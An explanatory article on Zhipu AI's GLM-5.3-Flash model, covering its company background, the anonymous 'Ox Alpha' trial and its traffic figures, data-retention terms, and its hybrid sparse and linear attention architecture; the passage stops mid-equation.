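# GLM-5.3-Flash: Zhipu AI's open multimodal model served on Chinese-made chips

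## Zhipu, the GLM-5 series and the August 2026 release

GLM-5.3-Flash is a large language model released on 26 August 2026 by the Beijing company Zhipu AI, which trades abroad as Z.ai. It takes in text, images and video and writes text. Anyone may download and run it under the permissive MIT license. On Zhipu's own coding test, the model scored 29.0, against 29.5 for Claude Opus 4.8 from the US company Anthropic, according to Zhipu's release document, *GLM-5.3-Flash*. The news site China.org.cn reported in *Zhipu AI presenta el GLM-5.3-Flash con 100 000 chips chinos* (2026) that the model costs about a tenth as much to use as GLM-5.3, the larger model Zhipu had launched twelve days earlier, and that Zhipu serves it entirely on 100,000 Chinese-made chips. Before the release, developers had used the model for days under the name Ox Alpha without knowing whose it was, a trial that Zhipu acknowledged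 at the launch, according to TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026).

### The company

Zhipu began in 2019 as an offshoot of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Chief executive Zhang Peng and Professor Tang Jie lead the company, according to Caixin Global's *China's Zhipu AI Jumps in Hong Kong Debut* (2026). It still has ties to the university, and the technical papers on its recent models carry both names. TechCentral reported in January 2025 that Tencent and Alibaba, two of China's largest internet companies, had invested in Zhipu.

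A US trade restriction prompted TechCentral's coverage. On 15 January 2025 the US Commerce Department announced that it was adding ten Chinese AI entities to its Entity List, a register of organisations that Washington regards as a risk to national security or foreign policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025) that they were added because they advance China's military modernization through AI research. Zhipu's main company and several firms that bear its name are among the ten. The rule took effect the next day. Under its text in the Federal Register (2025), anyone who wants to supply Zhipu with goods, software or technology covered by US export rules needs a license, which officials will refuse by default. *Chinese AI-related firm Zhipu says strongly opposes inclusion in US export control*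 (Cash, 2025) reports that Zhipu "strongly opposes" the decision and said it lacked a factual basis. So well before August 2026, Zhipu had a practical reason to get its models running on Chinese chips.

Zhipu went public in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 under the name Knowledge Atlas Technology, becoming the world's first large language model developer to list its shares. Its law firm, Linklaters (2026), puts the proceeds at about HK$4.35 billion, while Caixin Global gives HK$4.17 billion, with 70% set aside for research and development. The shares closed their first day up 12.4%, valuing the company at US$7.4 billion, according to Lv (2026) in *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut*. In July, Zhipu sold new shares for another US$4 billion, more than half its January valuation, with Linklaters (2026) again advising.

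Most of Zhipu's recent effort has gone into models that write software. Its main technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), is subtitled "from Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering". Vibe coding means asking a model for a program in plain words and accepting whatever it produces. In agentic engineering, the model plans, runs tools, tests its own code and keeps working. *GLM-5.1* describes a model that can do this for up to eight hours on a single task. Zhipu also sells programmers a subscription, the GLM Coding Plan. Its work on vision fell behind in the meantime. According to LatePost's *智谱推出对标DeepSeek的轻量旗舰模型，由10万国产卡支持*, Flash is Zhipu's first new multimodal model (one that handles more than text) since the company made coding the centre of its strategy.

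### Tokens, parameters and attention

A language model works on tokens, which are units of text that are often parts of words. "Unreadable", for example, might split into "un", "read" and "able". GLM-5.2, the model from which GLM-5.3 descends, has a vocabulary of 154,880 tokens, according to *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3*, a reference page by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. The model reads a row of tokens, calculates how likely each entry in the vocabulary is to come next, picks one, adds it to the row and starts again. Companies bill by the token, usually per million.

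GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training and uses to calculate its output. In the formula y = 3x + 2, the parameters are 3 and 2. At two bytes each, the model's parameters take up 640 gigabytes, and running it at that precision requires enough memory to hold all of them.

Each token uses only a fraction of the parameters, because these models use a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. Most layers of GLM-5.2 have 256 of these sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks eight of them for each token. One further expert handles every token. The router's choice can vary with context, so the word "return" may go through different experts in a Python program than in a letter. The parameters that a single token uses are called active parameters. Flash has 18 billion of them,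 about 6% of its total. As a rule of thumb, a model does one multiplication and one addition per active parameter for each token, so Flash needs somewhat less than half the computation of a model with 40 billion active parameters. Releases state both counts because memory use depends on the total and computation depends on the active count.

Attention is the step in which the model uses earlier tokens to interpret the current one. In "Maria took the cake out of the oven and ate it", the model has to connect "it" with "cake" rather than "oven". Each earlier token has a key and a value, both lists of numbers, and the current token has a query. The better the query matches a key, the more the corresponding value contributes to the model's representation of the current token. In standard attention, the model compares every token with all earlier ones, so the number of comparisons grows roughly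 with the square of the text's length. Each time the model applies the step, a text of 1,000 tokens takes about 500,000 comparisons, and a text of 1 million tokens takes about 500 billion. Flash uses both of the main methods for reducing this work. Sparse attention compares each token with only a selected subset of earlier tokens, and linear attention compresses the earlier tokens into a state of fixed size.

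The keys and values of past tokens do not change as the answer grows, so the serving software stores them in the KV cache. After reading a 10,000-token prompt and writing 500 tokens, a model produces the next token by looking up the stored keys and values of those 10,500 tokens instead of recomputing them. This saves computation but uses more memory. The design in *GLM-5* stores 576 numbers per token in each layer. With GLM-5.2's 78 layers and two bytes per number, a single conversation of a million tokens takes about 90 gigabytes.

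A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can process at once. A window of 200,000 tokens can hold one long novel in English, and a window of 1 million can hold five, or the source code of a medium-sized program.

Training sets a model's parameters. Inference, also called serving, is running the trained model to answer requests, such as a user asking it to fix a bug. Zhipu trained Flash on a corpus of 30 trillion tokens before release. Its claim about 100,000 Chinese chips concerns inference.

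A model's weights are its parameters, and they are open when anyone may download and run them, whatever the license terms. A hospital could run such a model on its own machines without sending patient data to Zhipu. The MIT license is a short open-source software license that lets people use, change, pass on and sell what it covers, as long as they keep the copyright notice. Under this license, a firm could train Flash further on tax law and sell the result under its own brand without paying Zhipu.

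### From GLM-4.5 to GLM-5.3-Flash

The current line starts with GLM-4.5, which already combined coding, reasoning and work as an agent (*GLM-4.5*, 2025). GLM-5, released in February 2026, was roughly twice as large. GLM-5.1 followed on 7 April, according to third-party documentation cited in SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.1*, and GLM-5.2 followed in June. Both have the same dimensions as GLM-5, according to the model list in Zhipu's code repository, *GLM-5* (2026). Zhipu released GLM-5.3 on 14 August.

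| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Context window (tokens) | License |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | 355 billion | 32 billion | 128,000 | MIT |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 200,000 | MIT |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 200,000 | MIT |
| GLM-5.2 | mid-June 2026 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 1 million | MIT |
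| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 1 million | Zhipu's own, close to MIT |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 26 August 2026 | 320 billion | 18 billion | 1 million | MIT |

Sources differ on some of these figures. SemiAnalysis found 753 billion parameters in the files of GLM-5.2, while Zhipu has given a rounded figure of 744 billion for the family since GLM-5. Articles on GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 use either number. The Chinese press often gave 300 billion for Flash, while a count of the published files gives 321.3 billion, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. LatePost dates GLM-5.2 to 13 June, and SemiAnalysis dates it to 16 June, when the download page appeared. The least reliable entry is GLM-4.5's context window, which comes from *GLM-5.1*, an unofficial page on the model family.

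GLM-5.3 is the only model in the table without a plain MIT license. Zhipu added a condition to the MIT wording that requires a company to pass Zhipu's security review before using GLM-5.3 commercially if it sells access to models as a service and, together with its affiliates, takes in more than US$10 billion in any twelve months. *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) groups this with similar moves by other leading Chinese developers, whose licenses have become stricter in 2026 while Google and Meta have loosened theirs. Zhipu also held back GLM-5.3's weights after the launch for further safety evaluation, as reported in TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026). Zhipu did not add the license condition to Flash or hold back its weights.

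### How Flash relates to GLM-5.3

The names suggest that Flash is a small edition of GLM-5.3. It is a separate model, and GLM-5.3's close relative is GLM-5.2.

Zhipu first trains a base model to predict the next token in text and code. For GLM-5, this took 28.5 trillion tokens, including a middle phase that extended the context window from 4,000 tokens to 200,000. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and complete tasks. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the actions that earned a good score more likely.

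For GLM-5.3, Zhipu reused the base of GLM-5.2 and repeated only the post-training, on a larger scale. "Every gain comes from post-training", the company wrote in its model card, *GLM-5.3*. DeepLearning.AI's article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes the method. Zhipu set up many simulated workplaces and had AI agents build some of them, because there were too many for its staff to build by hand. In one, the model had to find out why a machine-learning pipeline had slowed down, speed it up and prove that the output was no worse. A second agent graded the attempts, and Zhipu trusted a grader only if it passed a correct solution and failed an untouched or unfinished one.

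Two outside observations fit this account. The parameter count that noze gives for GLM-5.3, 753.3 billion, matches SemiAnalysis's count for GLM-5.2, as one would expect if the structure had not changed. The improvement also appears outside Zhipu's own tests. GLM-5.3 scored 60, seven points above GLM-5.2, on the Intelligence Index, which the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from nine evaluations. That is a large gain for two months of further training on an unchanged base.

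Flash, by contrast, "starts from a newly trained base model" with a new architecture and training recipe, according to Zhipu's model card, reproduced in AMAImedia's *GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026). Its training data mixed text and images from the start, whereas GLM-5.3 handles only text. Flash has 45 layers, compared with 78 in GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*, the machine-learning researcher Raschka counts 34 Flash layers that use linear attention, which GLM-5.3 does not have.

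The attention layers alone do not show whether Flash was trained separately from GLM-5.3, because a finished model can be refitted with new ones. *GLM-5* describes how Zhipu's researchers converted half the layers of an older 9-billion-parameter model to linear attention while reusing its weights, with some loss of accuracy on long texts. But Flash also differs from GLM-5.3 in depth, size and the types of input it accepts, and these differences, together with Zhipu's explicit statement, leave little doubt that it was trained separately. Raschka calls the mixture-of-experts part of Flash a scaled-down version of GLM-5.2's, but he is describing the network's design, which Flash could share without reusing any trained weights.

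It is less clear how much Flash learned from the larger GLM models. Developers often make small models by distillation, or training them to imitate a larger model's output, and LatePost contrasts Flash with such models. Flash has a new base, but it could still have been trained to imitate a larger model later. Zhipu says it used synthetic data to teach Flash visual coding, but its release document does not identify the model that generated the data.

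Zhipu compared the base models before any post-training and reports that Flash beat GLM-4.5 overall and was competitive with GLM-5 on most tests, with less than half as many parameters as GLM-5, both total and active. If these results hold, most of the saving in Flash comes from better design and data, and Flash could also get at least some of the gains that post-training brought to GLM-5.3. Zhipu says it is already scaling the same recipe up to larger models.

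## The anonymous trial as "Ox Alpha"

Zhipu tested Flash in public for six days before identifying itself as the developer. From 20 August 2026, developers could use the model for free on the platforms OpenRouter and OpenCode, under the name Ox Alpha. At the launch, Zhipu cited record traffic on both platforms and said Chinese chips had handled all of it. The published figures for that traffic differ by a factor of ten.

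### How OpenRouter offers models without naming their makers

OpenRouter gives developers access to models from many companies through one account. When several companies host the same model, OpenRouter picks one for each request by price and speed and switches to another if the first fails, according to its page on Flash, *Z.ai* (2026). OpenCode is an open-source coding agent that runs in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. A programmer describes a task, and OpenCode sends the relevant files to a model and carries out the edits and tests the model specifies.

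A company can test an unreleased model through OpenRouter's Stealth Program by offering it free for a limited time, and OpenRouter keeps the company's name secret on request. Users provide their data in exchange for free access, which OpenRouter's *Stealth Program End User License Agreement* (2026) grants "in consideration for the provision of your User Content". The current agreement dates from 14 September, after the trial, but OpenRouter's general terms have referred to a separate agreement for such models since 7 July, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026).

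OpenAI tested an unreleased model anonymously in 2025. Roo Code's *We Shipped a Stealth Model in 24 Hours Without Leaking the Provider* (2025) lists details that can reveal a model's maker and take some work to hide: the wording of error messages, the format of message IDs and how the model splits text into tokens.

### From the first guesses to Zhipu's admission

OpenCode announced on 20 August that Ox Alpha would be free for a week with almost no usage limits, and that the model's provider had capacity for 100 trillion tokens a day. OpenRouter emailed users that free access through its own service would run until 24 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha* (2026). The Next Web's *A free AI model is winning over developers* reports that Patrick Collison, chief executive of the payments company Stripe, tried the model and called it "very impressive".

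Within a day the developer Ben Davis was "99% certain" that the model came from Zhipu. *神秘AI模型编程测试超越GPT-5.6和Claude，技术特征指向智谱未发布新模型* (李) describes his evidence. Hosted models return the number of tokens each prompt used, and because each vocabulary splits text differently, these counts can help identify the model. Davis sent 25 prompts to Ox Alpha and GLM-5.3, and Ox Alpha's count was always 75 tokens higher. This suggests that the two models share a vocabulary and that Ox Alpha adds a fixed block of hidden text around each prompt. Four test videos also used the same number of tokens on Ox Alpha as on GLM-5V-Turbo, an earlier Zhipu model that accepts video. Ox Alpha refused audio, which is accepted by MiMo v2.5, another candidate from the phone maker Xiaomi.

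A second developer, known as unclecode, built a tool that sends nine probes to an anonymous model and compares its responses with those of known models. Ox Alpha matched GLM-5.3 on six of the nine probes, including all four token counts. The best candidate from any other company matched at most two of those counts. According to SiliconANGLE, he warned that such matches "prove shared infrastructure, not identity".

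Other testers disagreed. Some thought Ox Alpha used cl100k_base, an OpenAI vocabulary, and suspicion moved to MAI 2, a model Microsoft was preparing, according to the newsletter *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha*. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, was a weak candidate because its token counts did not match. By the weekend, the analyst Andrew Curran thought people were "less sure of anything" than the night before.

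Zhipu confirmed on the evening of 26 August that Ox Alpha was its model. Davis had identified the company correctly but overestimated the model's size. Because Ox Alpha wrote at nearly the same speed as GLM-5V-Turbo, he had guessed that it also had about 40 billion active parameters, more than twice the real number. Speed is a poor guide to size when the tester does not know which chips are running the model or how many users share them.

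An earlier model had also suggested that Ox Alpha came from Zhipu. Shortly before the Chinese New Year in February, an early version of GLM-5 appeared on OpenRouter as Pony Alpha. The name alluded to the Year of the Horse, LatePost notes. Ox Alpha's Chinese nickname, Niu Lai, is also the title of a film then popular in China, which inspired the code name, according to 龙 in *智谱新模型“牛来”跑在10万国产卡上，SemiAnalaysis评价“英伟达护城河再受考验*. Zhipu ran the Ox Alpha trial on two platforms and also used it for its first attempt to serve large-scale traffic from a cluster of Chinese chips, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026).

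### How much traffic Ox Alpha handled

Four figures for the trial's token traffic are widely repeated. LatePost reported over 50 trillion tokens in five days. *Zhipu AI presenta el GLM-5.3-Flash con 100 000 chips chinos* cites the Chinese business outlet Caixin for a figure of over 60 trillion across OpenRouter and OpenCode, and *10万张国产卡撑起智谱新模型线上流量* (吕, 2026), a report for the business outlet Yicai, gives 62 trillion for the same two platforms. 龙 quotes a post in which SemiAnalysis wrote of 100 trillion tokens of free traffic a day. Yicai Global also reported 23.2 trillion tokens on OpenRouter alone in the seven days to 25 August, six of which fell within the trial.

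| Source | Tokens | Period | Implied daily rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatePost | over 50 trillion | five days | over 10 trillion |
| Caixin | over 60 trillion | whole trial, about six days | about 10 trillion |
| 吕 | 62 trillion | whole trial, about six days | about 10 trillion |
| Yicai Global, OpenRouter only | 23.2 trillion | 20 to 25 August | about 4 trillion |
| SemiAnalysis | none given | none given | 100 trillion |

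The first three figures are consistent with a single growing total measured on different days. They may all come from Zhipu, so their agreement may not be independent confirmation. The OpenRouter count is a better check because the platform publishes it.

It also agrees with OpenRouter's weekly rankings. According to *中国AI大模型调用量连续十八周领跑* (宋, 2026), Ox Alpha processed 15.7 trillion tokens there in the week of 24 to 30 August, 36% more than the week before. This implies that it processed about 11.5 trillion in the previous week, when it was available for only four days, and about 27 trillion on OpenRouter over the whole trial. If the two platforms' counts do not overlap, OpenCode handled the remaining 35 trillion or so.

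The figure of 100 trillion tokens a day almost certainly comes from OpenCode's launch announcement, where it described the capacity that the provider had prepared. It cannot be traffic, because five days at that rate would come to 500 trillion tokens, ten times the total that 龙 reports in the same article. All models on OpenRouter together processed 113 trillion tokens in the week of 24 to 30 August. Ox Alpha's actual traffic used about a tenth of the prepared capacity.

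### What free traffic can and cannot show

The trial put a heavy load on Zhipu's servers. Ten trillion tokens a day is more than half of what OpenRouter was handling for all models combined. The service coped on average, but some users had problems. Tabbit, which makes a client program for AI models, collected public replies to OpenCode's announcement in which users reported overload, runs that stopped midway and speeds of about 20 tokens a second. Another user ran about 40 Ox Alpha agents at once and measured a median delay of 26.8 seconds. The cause may have been demand far above the daily average at busy hours, usable capacity well below 100 trillion, or a bottleneck at OpenCode rather than at Zhipu.

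By 25 August, Ox Alpha had processed twice as many tokens on OpenRouter as the next model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731. Yicai Global cautions that token counts do not measure users, requests, completed tasks or income, and coding agents inflate them. An agent resends much of the conversation and many of the files at every step. BigGo Finance's *Mystery 'Ox Alpha' Model That Took Silicon Valley by Storm* (2026) reports that OpenRouter users called Ox Alpha more than 340 million times in a week. That works out at roughly 70,000 tokens per call. Davis recorded one task in which the model used tools 69 times. If each use took a separate call of average length, that task consumed almost 5 million tokens.

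The traffic also doesn't show that developers would have paid for the model, because it was free. Tian Feng, former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, argued that developers had backed it with real paid usage without knowing who made it. He was right that the brand did not influence developers, but wrong that the usage was paid. For a developer whose agent uses 5 million tokens per task, even a mediocre model is worth trying if it is free.

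Early test scores, which were too high, probably attracted some of the users. Davis first ran ten tasks from DeepSWE, a software engineering test, and Ox Alpha solved eight of them (80%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 52%. Davis warned that ten tasks were very few. When he ran the full set, Ox Alpha performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium setting, according to SiliconANGLE.

### What the platforms told users about their prompts

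On the model's page, *Ox Alpha* (2026), OpenRouter told users that the provider retained their prompts and the model's answers but did not train on them. For all other uses, it referred them to the Stealth Program's terms. OpenCode also did not name its provider, but it advertised zero retention on its route. A viral video claimed zero retention for Ox Alpha, but Le Recul's *Une IA anonyme a récolté le code de milliers de développeurs* (2026) points out that OpenRouter stated the opposite on its page. The video may have applied OpenCode's terms to both platforms.

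Under the September version of the agreement, OpenRouter replaces each user's identity with a scrambled identifier and contractually forbids providers from working out who the user is. This does little to protect a company whose source code contains its name or passwords. The agreement also requires users to have the right to share whatever they submit and to leave out health and financial information.

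European companies also faced a data protection problem. The law requires a contract with a named processor and an assessment of where the data goes, and The Next Web argued that neither is possible with an anonymous provider. US companies that gave Ox Alpha proprietary code may have unknowingly passed technology to a company on the Entity List. After the admission, OpenRouter added Zhipu's name to the page and repeated that the provider had retained the prompts. It also repeated that the provider was not training on them, which outsiders cannot check.

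### Usage once the model had a name and a price

Zhipu sold Flash at half price for the first two weeks. OpenRouter's rankings for those weeks and the ones after appear in DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨智谱、DeepSeek、腾讯“近身肉搏”，韩国首现上榜选手*, 宋's *中国AI大模型调用量连续二十周领跑* (2026), and Chu's *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (2026). The shares in the last column are calculated from their totals.

| Week (2026) | Name on OpenRouter | Tokens | Rank | Share of all tokens |
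|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24–30 August | Ox Alpha (free) | 15.7 trillion | 1 | 14% |
| 24–30 August | GLM-5.3-Flash | 6.16 trillion | 6 | 5% |
| 31 August–6 September | GLM-5.3-Flash | 12.4 trillion | 3 | 11% |
| 7–13 September | GLM-5.3-Flash | 11.9 trillion | 3 | 9% |
| 5–11 October | GLM-5.3-Flash | 12.2 trillion | 2 | 7% |

In its first full week on sale, Flash averaged about 1.8 trillion tokens a day on OpenRouter, a little under half the rate of the free trial. That is a small drop for a product that had just stopped being free, and usage then stayed almost level for weeks. 财经网's *GLM-5.3-Flash调用量暴增73%，智谱登顶OpenRouter* (2026) reports that Flash topped the daily ranking on 22 September with 4.36 trillion tokens, but the October figures show that this was a spike. Coding remained a major use. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sends Flash more traffic on OpenRouter than any other app.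 These later figures are better evidence of willingness to pay than the trial is, though only at very low prices.

Little of the money went to Zhipu, because other companies can host the open weights. Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026) estimates that Zhipu's own servers handled 844 billion tokens through OpenRouter across all its models on 9 September, around the end of the half-price offer, and 210 billion two days later. Flash's total across all hosts fell by only 4% that week, so many users seem to have switched hosts but kept the model. On 11 October Zhipu served about 61 billion Flash tokens through OpenRouter, worth about US$10,000 at list prices. That was roughly 4% of the model's daily average there that week.

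Competition also grew when DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash on 10 September. A month later the model was processing 41 trillion tokens a week, more than three times as many as Zhipu's. In the week to 22 November, DeepSeek held the top two places for the fifth week running, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

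## How the model is built: sparse experts and two kinds of attention

Every token passes through all 45 of Flash's layers in order. Two features reduce the computation and memory this takes. Each token uses only 8 of the 288 experts in a layer, and about three in four layers use a fixed-size summary of the earlier text instead of the text itself. *GLM-5.3-Flash* reports that, on average per layer, attention computation is 3.01 times lower than in GLM-5.3 and the KV cache is 4.44 times smaller. Flash also has 33 fewer layers than GLM-5.3, so the reductions for the whole model are larger.

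### One token's path through the layers

Suppose a programmer has asked Flash to repair a function, and the model has just written the word "return". The model turns this token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it to the first layer. Each layer changes the vector in two steps. Attention adds information from earlier tokens, such as the name of the variable to return. The experts then process the vector without using any other token. After layer 45, the model uses the vector to predict the next token. Images go through a separate vision encoder and then through the same 45 layers.

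According to Raschka, the 34 linear layers use Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), a method from the Chinese developer Moonshot. The other 11 layers use sparse attention and combine two methods from DeepSeek, multi-head latent attention (MLA) and DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA). One sparse layer usually follows every three KDA layers. Eleven such groups account for 44 of the 45 layers, and the remaining layer uses KDA.

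The model has few layers for its size. GLM-4.5, which is only about a tenth larger, had 92, about twice as many. Layers run one after another, so having fewer of them shortens the wait for each token.

### Choosing 8 experts out of 288

The router gives each expert a score between 0 and 1. It compares the token's vector x with a vector eᵢ that training has produced for expert i:

sᵢ = σ(x · eᵢ)

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The function σ, called the sigmoid, squeezes that sum into the range from 0 to 1. The router then takes the eight experts with the highest values of sᵢ + bᵢ, where bᵢ is a small correction for each expert, and the layer computes

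y = E₀(x) + Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x), where gᵢ = λ sᵢ / Σ sⱼ

Both sums run over the eight chosen experts. E₀ is the shared expert, which handles every token, and λ is a constant. If only two experts were chosen, with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, their weights would be 0.6 and 0.4 before multiplying by λ.

The correction bᵢ keeps the experts evenly loaded. Without it, a few experts could receive most of the tokens early in training, improve faster than the others and receive still more. Training raises bᵢ for experts that receive too few tokens and lowers it for those that receive too many. The correction affects which experts the router picks but not how much weight each gets. SemiAnalysis lists this scheme for GLM-5.2, with λ set to 2.5. Flash has a scaled-down version of GLM-5.2's expert layers, so the same formula should apply, though λ may differ.

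A token uses 18 billion of the model's 320 billion parameters, or 5.6%, even though the router selects only 8 of 288 experts, or 2.8%. The share of parameters is higher because every token also uses parts such as attention and the shared expert. These figures imply that the 288-expert pools hold roughly 311 billion parameters and everything else about 9 billion. So the router chooses about half of the parameters a token uses, and the rest are the same for every token.

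Routing saves no storage, because the next token may need any expert. The standard download stores most parameters in one byte each and takes up about 306 GiB (329 gigabytes), according to *zai-org/GLM-5.3-Flash*, a setup guide from vLLM, an open-source project for serving models. Routing also reduces memory traffic less on busy servers. If 64 tokens from different users passed through a layer together and their choices were random, they would use about 84% of its experts. The server would have to read most of the layer's parameters from memory, though it could spread that reading over 64 tokens.

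### Kimi Delta Attention: a summary of fixed size

Instead of a growing KV cache, KDA keeps a table of numbers, called the state, and changes it with each new token. If token t has key kₜ, value vₜ and query qₜ, the update rule and the output are

Sₜ = (I − βₜ kₜ kₜᵀ) Diag(αₜ) Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ kₜ vₜᵀ

oₜ = Sₜᵀ qₜ

The calculation has four parts:

1. The model multiplies each row of the old state Sₜ₋₁ by a number between 0 and 1 from the list αₜ, so older content fades. Each row has its own rate, which lets some information last much longer than the rest.
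2. It looks up what the faded state currently holds under the key kₜ.
3. It replaces some or all of that content with the new value vₜ. The number βₜ, also between 0 and 1, sets how much.
4. It reads the state with the query qₜ to produce the output oₜ.

In the third part, the "delta" in the name, the model writes only the difference between the new value and what the state already held. If a program sets x = 3 and later x = 5, simpler linear attention adds both entries under the same key, so a later lookup of x returns a mixture of 3 and 5. With βₜ = 1, KDA removes the 3 and writes the 5. This works cleanly only if keys have length 1; otherwise the erasing term removes too much or too little. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* notes that Flash rescales its keys and queries to that length.

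The state is the same size after a million tokens as after a hundred, and each update takes the same amount of work, but the state's capacity is limited. A state with 128 rows, for example, can hold at most 128 keys that do not overlap at all. Beyond that, new entries interfere with old ones. KDA can keep track of the current function, the indentation and the topic of a conversation, but it cannot reliably reproduce an arbitrary line from 600,000 tokens earlier. The loss of accuracy in Zhipu's earlier conversion experiment fits this limit.

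### Sparse attention: finding the exact passage

The 11 sparse layers do keep a record of every earlier token. MLA shrinks that record, and DSA limits how much of it the model reads.

An attention layer runs many calculations in parallel, called heads, each with its own keys and values. GLM-5.2 has 64 heads per layer, and storing all their keys and values in full would take 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. With MLA, the model instead stores one compressed vector c of 512 numbers. Each head has a fixed matrix for computing its key from c and another for computing its value. The model never has to rebuild the keys, because if q is a head's query and W is its key matrix, then q · (Wc) equals (Wᵀq) · c. It can therefore transform the query once and compare it directly with the compressed vectors.

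GLM-5.2 stores another 64 numbers per token to mark the token's position, which brings its total to the 576 given earlier. Flash omits these positional numbers. SGLang, another open-source serving project, lists 512 compressed numbers and no positional part in its guide, *GLM-5.3-Flash*. The sparse layers still receive information about word order because the KDA layers before them process tokens in sequence and weaken older content.

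Even compressed, a million entries are too many to compare in full for every new token. DSA adds the indexer, a small component that estimates how relevant each earlier token s is to the current token t:

I(t, s) = Σⱼ wⱼ(t) · ReLU(qⱼ(t) · k(s))

The indexer has its own small heads, numbered j. Each compares a query from the current token with one short key from the earlier token. ReLU turns negative results into zero, and the weights wⱼ(t) set how much each head counts for this particular token. The model takes the k earlier tokens with the highest scores and runs ordinary attention over that set T alone:

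u(t) = Σ aₛ vₛ, where aₛ = exp(q · kₛ / √d) / Σ exp(q · kᵣ / √d)

Here s and r run over the tokens in T, and d is the length of a key. GLM-5.2's indexer has 32 heads with 128 numbers each, and k is 2,048. In a context of a million tokens, the main attention step therefore uses about 0.2% of the tokens.

Suppose Flash is repairing a function that calls parse_date, which the programmer defined 600,000 tokens earlier to read dates with the day before the month. The KDA state probably now contains little about that definition. But the indexer can give the definition's tokens high scores, and the sparse layer then reads their stored entries in full detail.

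A model made only of sparse layers, such as GLM-5.3, could do this too, but every layer would need a cache that grows with the text. It would also depend on the indexer, which can miss a relevant passage. A model made only of KDA layers would be cheaper to run than Flash but worse at exact recall. Zhipu uses Flash's KDA layers for local context and its sparse layers for retrieval from the whole text.

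Developers have not settled on the best ratio. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has about three KDA layers for each layer of full attention, and the South Korean company Upstage chose the same ratio. Raschka's gallery also includes models with five or seven KDA layers for each full one. Flash's three-to-one ratio is fairly cautious by comparison, since it gives a larger share of its layers to exact retrieval than some competitors do.

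Zhipu calls Flash the first open-source frontier model to combine sparse and linear attention. Raschka similarly calls it a "super hybrid", in contrast to Kimi K3, which combines KDA with full attention. Zhipu's claim depends on the qualifiers "open-source" and "frontier", because the gallery also lists an experimental model under Alibaba's Qwen license, released on the same day as Flash, with 36 linear layers and 12 sparse ones. Moonshot soon adopted Flash's combination too, converting all 24 of K3's full-attention layers to DSA for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November.

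### Making the indexer cheaper

With DSA, one part of the computation still grows with the square of the text's length. The main attention step reads only k tokens, but the indexer has to score every earlier token, as SemiAnalysis points out, citing the paper *IndexCache*. One of GLM-5.2's indexers does about 8,200 operations per earlier token, or 8.6 billion for each new token when the text is a million tokens long. With an indexer in each of the 78 layers, the total would be about 670 billion operations, far more than the 80 billion for the model's 40 billion active parameters.

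Zhipu's solution in GLM-5.2 was IndexShare. One layer in four runs the indexer, and the next three reuse its list of selected tokens. This works only if neighbouring layers need similar parts of the text, so Zhipu trained the base model with IndexShare from the middle phase of training onwards, on sequences of 128,000 tokens, rather than adding it to the finished model. Zhipu says the change cut the computation per token by a factor of 2.9 at a million tokens. This is consistent with a rough count, in which reducing 78 indexers to about 20 lowers the total from around 750 billion operations to around 250 billion, a factor of 3.

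Flash has a different solution, IndexPool, which combines the indexer keys of four tokens into one:

k̄ = a₁k₁ + a₂k₂ + a₃k₃ + a₄k₄

The indexer then has about 262,000 keys to score in a million-token text instead of 1,048,576. The weights a₁ to a₄ matter because a plain average could hide one important token, such as a function name, among three punctuation marks. *GLM 5.3 Flash GGUF*, by vcruz305, a developer who converted Flash for home computers, lists the component's parameters, and their names suggest that the weights depend on both the token's content and its place in the group. Pooling affects only the search. The sparse layers still store a separate compressed vector for every token, so the model can read individual tokens once the indexer has found them.

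Flash seems to have dropped IndexShare in its main layers. Raschka's figure for its cache, 11.6875 KiB per token, exactly matches 11 layers that each store 512 compressed numbers and a quarter of a 128-number indexer key. If some layers reused another layer's indexer, the cache would be smaller. Dropping IndexShare makes sense because three KDA layers lie between most sparse layers, and the model may need a different part of the text by the next sparse layer.

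If Flash's 11 indexers have 32 heads each, like GLM-5.2's, together they take about 24 billion operations for a new token at the end of a full context. The active parameters take another 36 billion, for a total of 60 billion, roughly a quarter of GLM-5.3's. In short conversations the indexers use almost no compute in either model, so Flash's advantage comes mainly from having fewer active parameters.

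### Four streams between the layers

In most language models, each layer receives a vector x, computes F(x), and outputs x + F(x). Information can then pass through dozens of layers without any of them having to reproduce it. But the single vector has to carry everything from the token's original meaning to the latest intermediate result.

Hyper-connections widen this path. Flash carries four parallel vectors, or streams, from layer to layer. If X is a table with one stream in each row, a step of the model computes

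X′ = M X + w_out F(w_in X)

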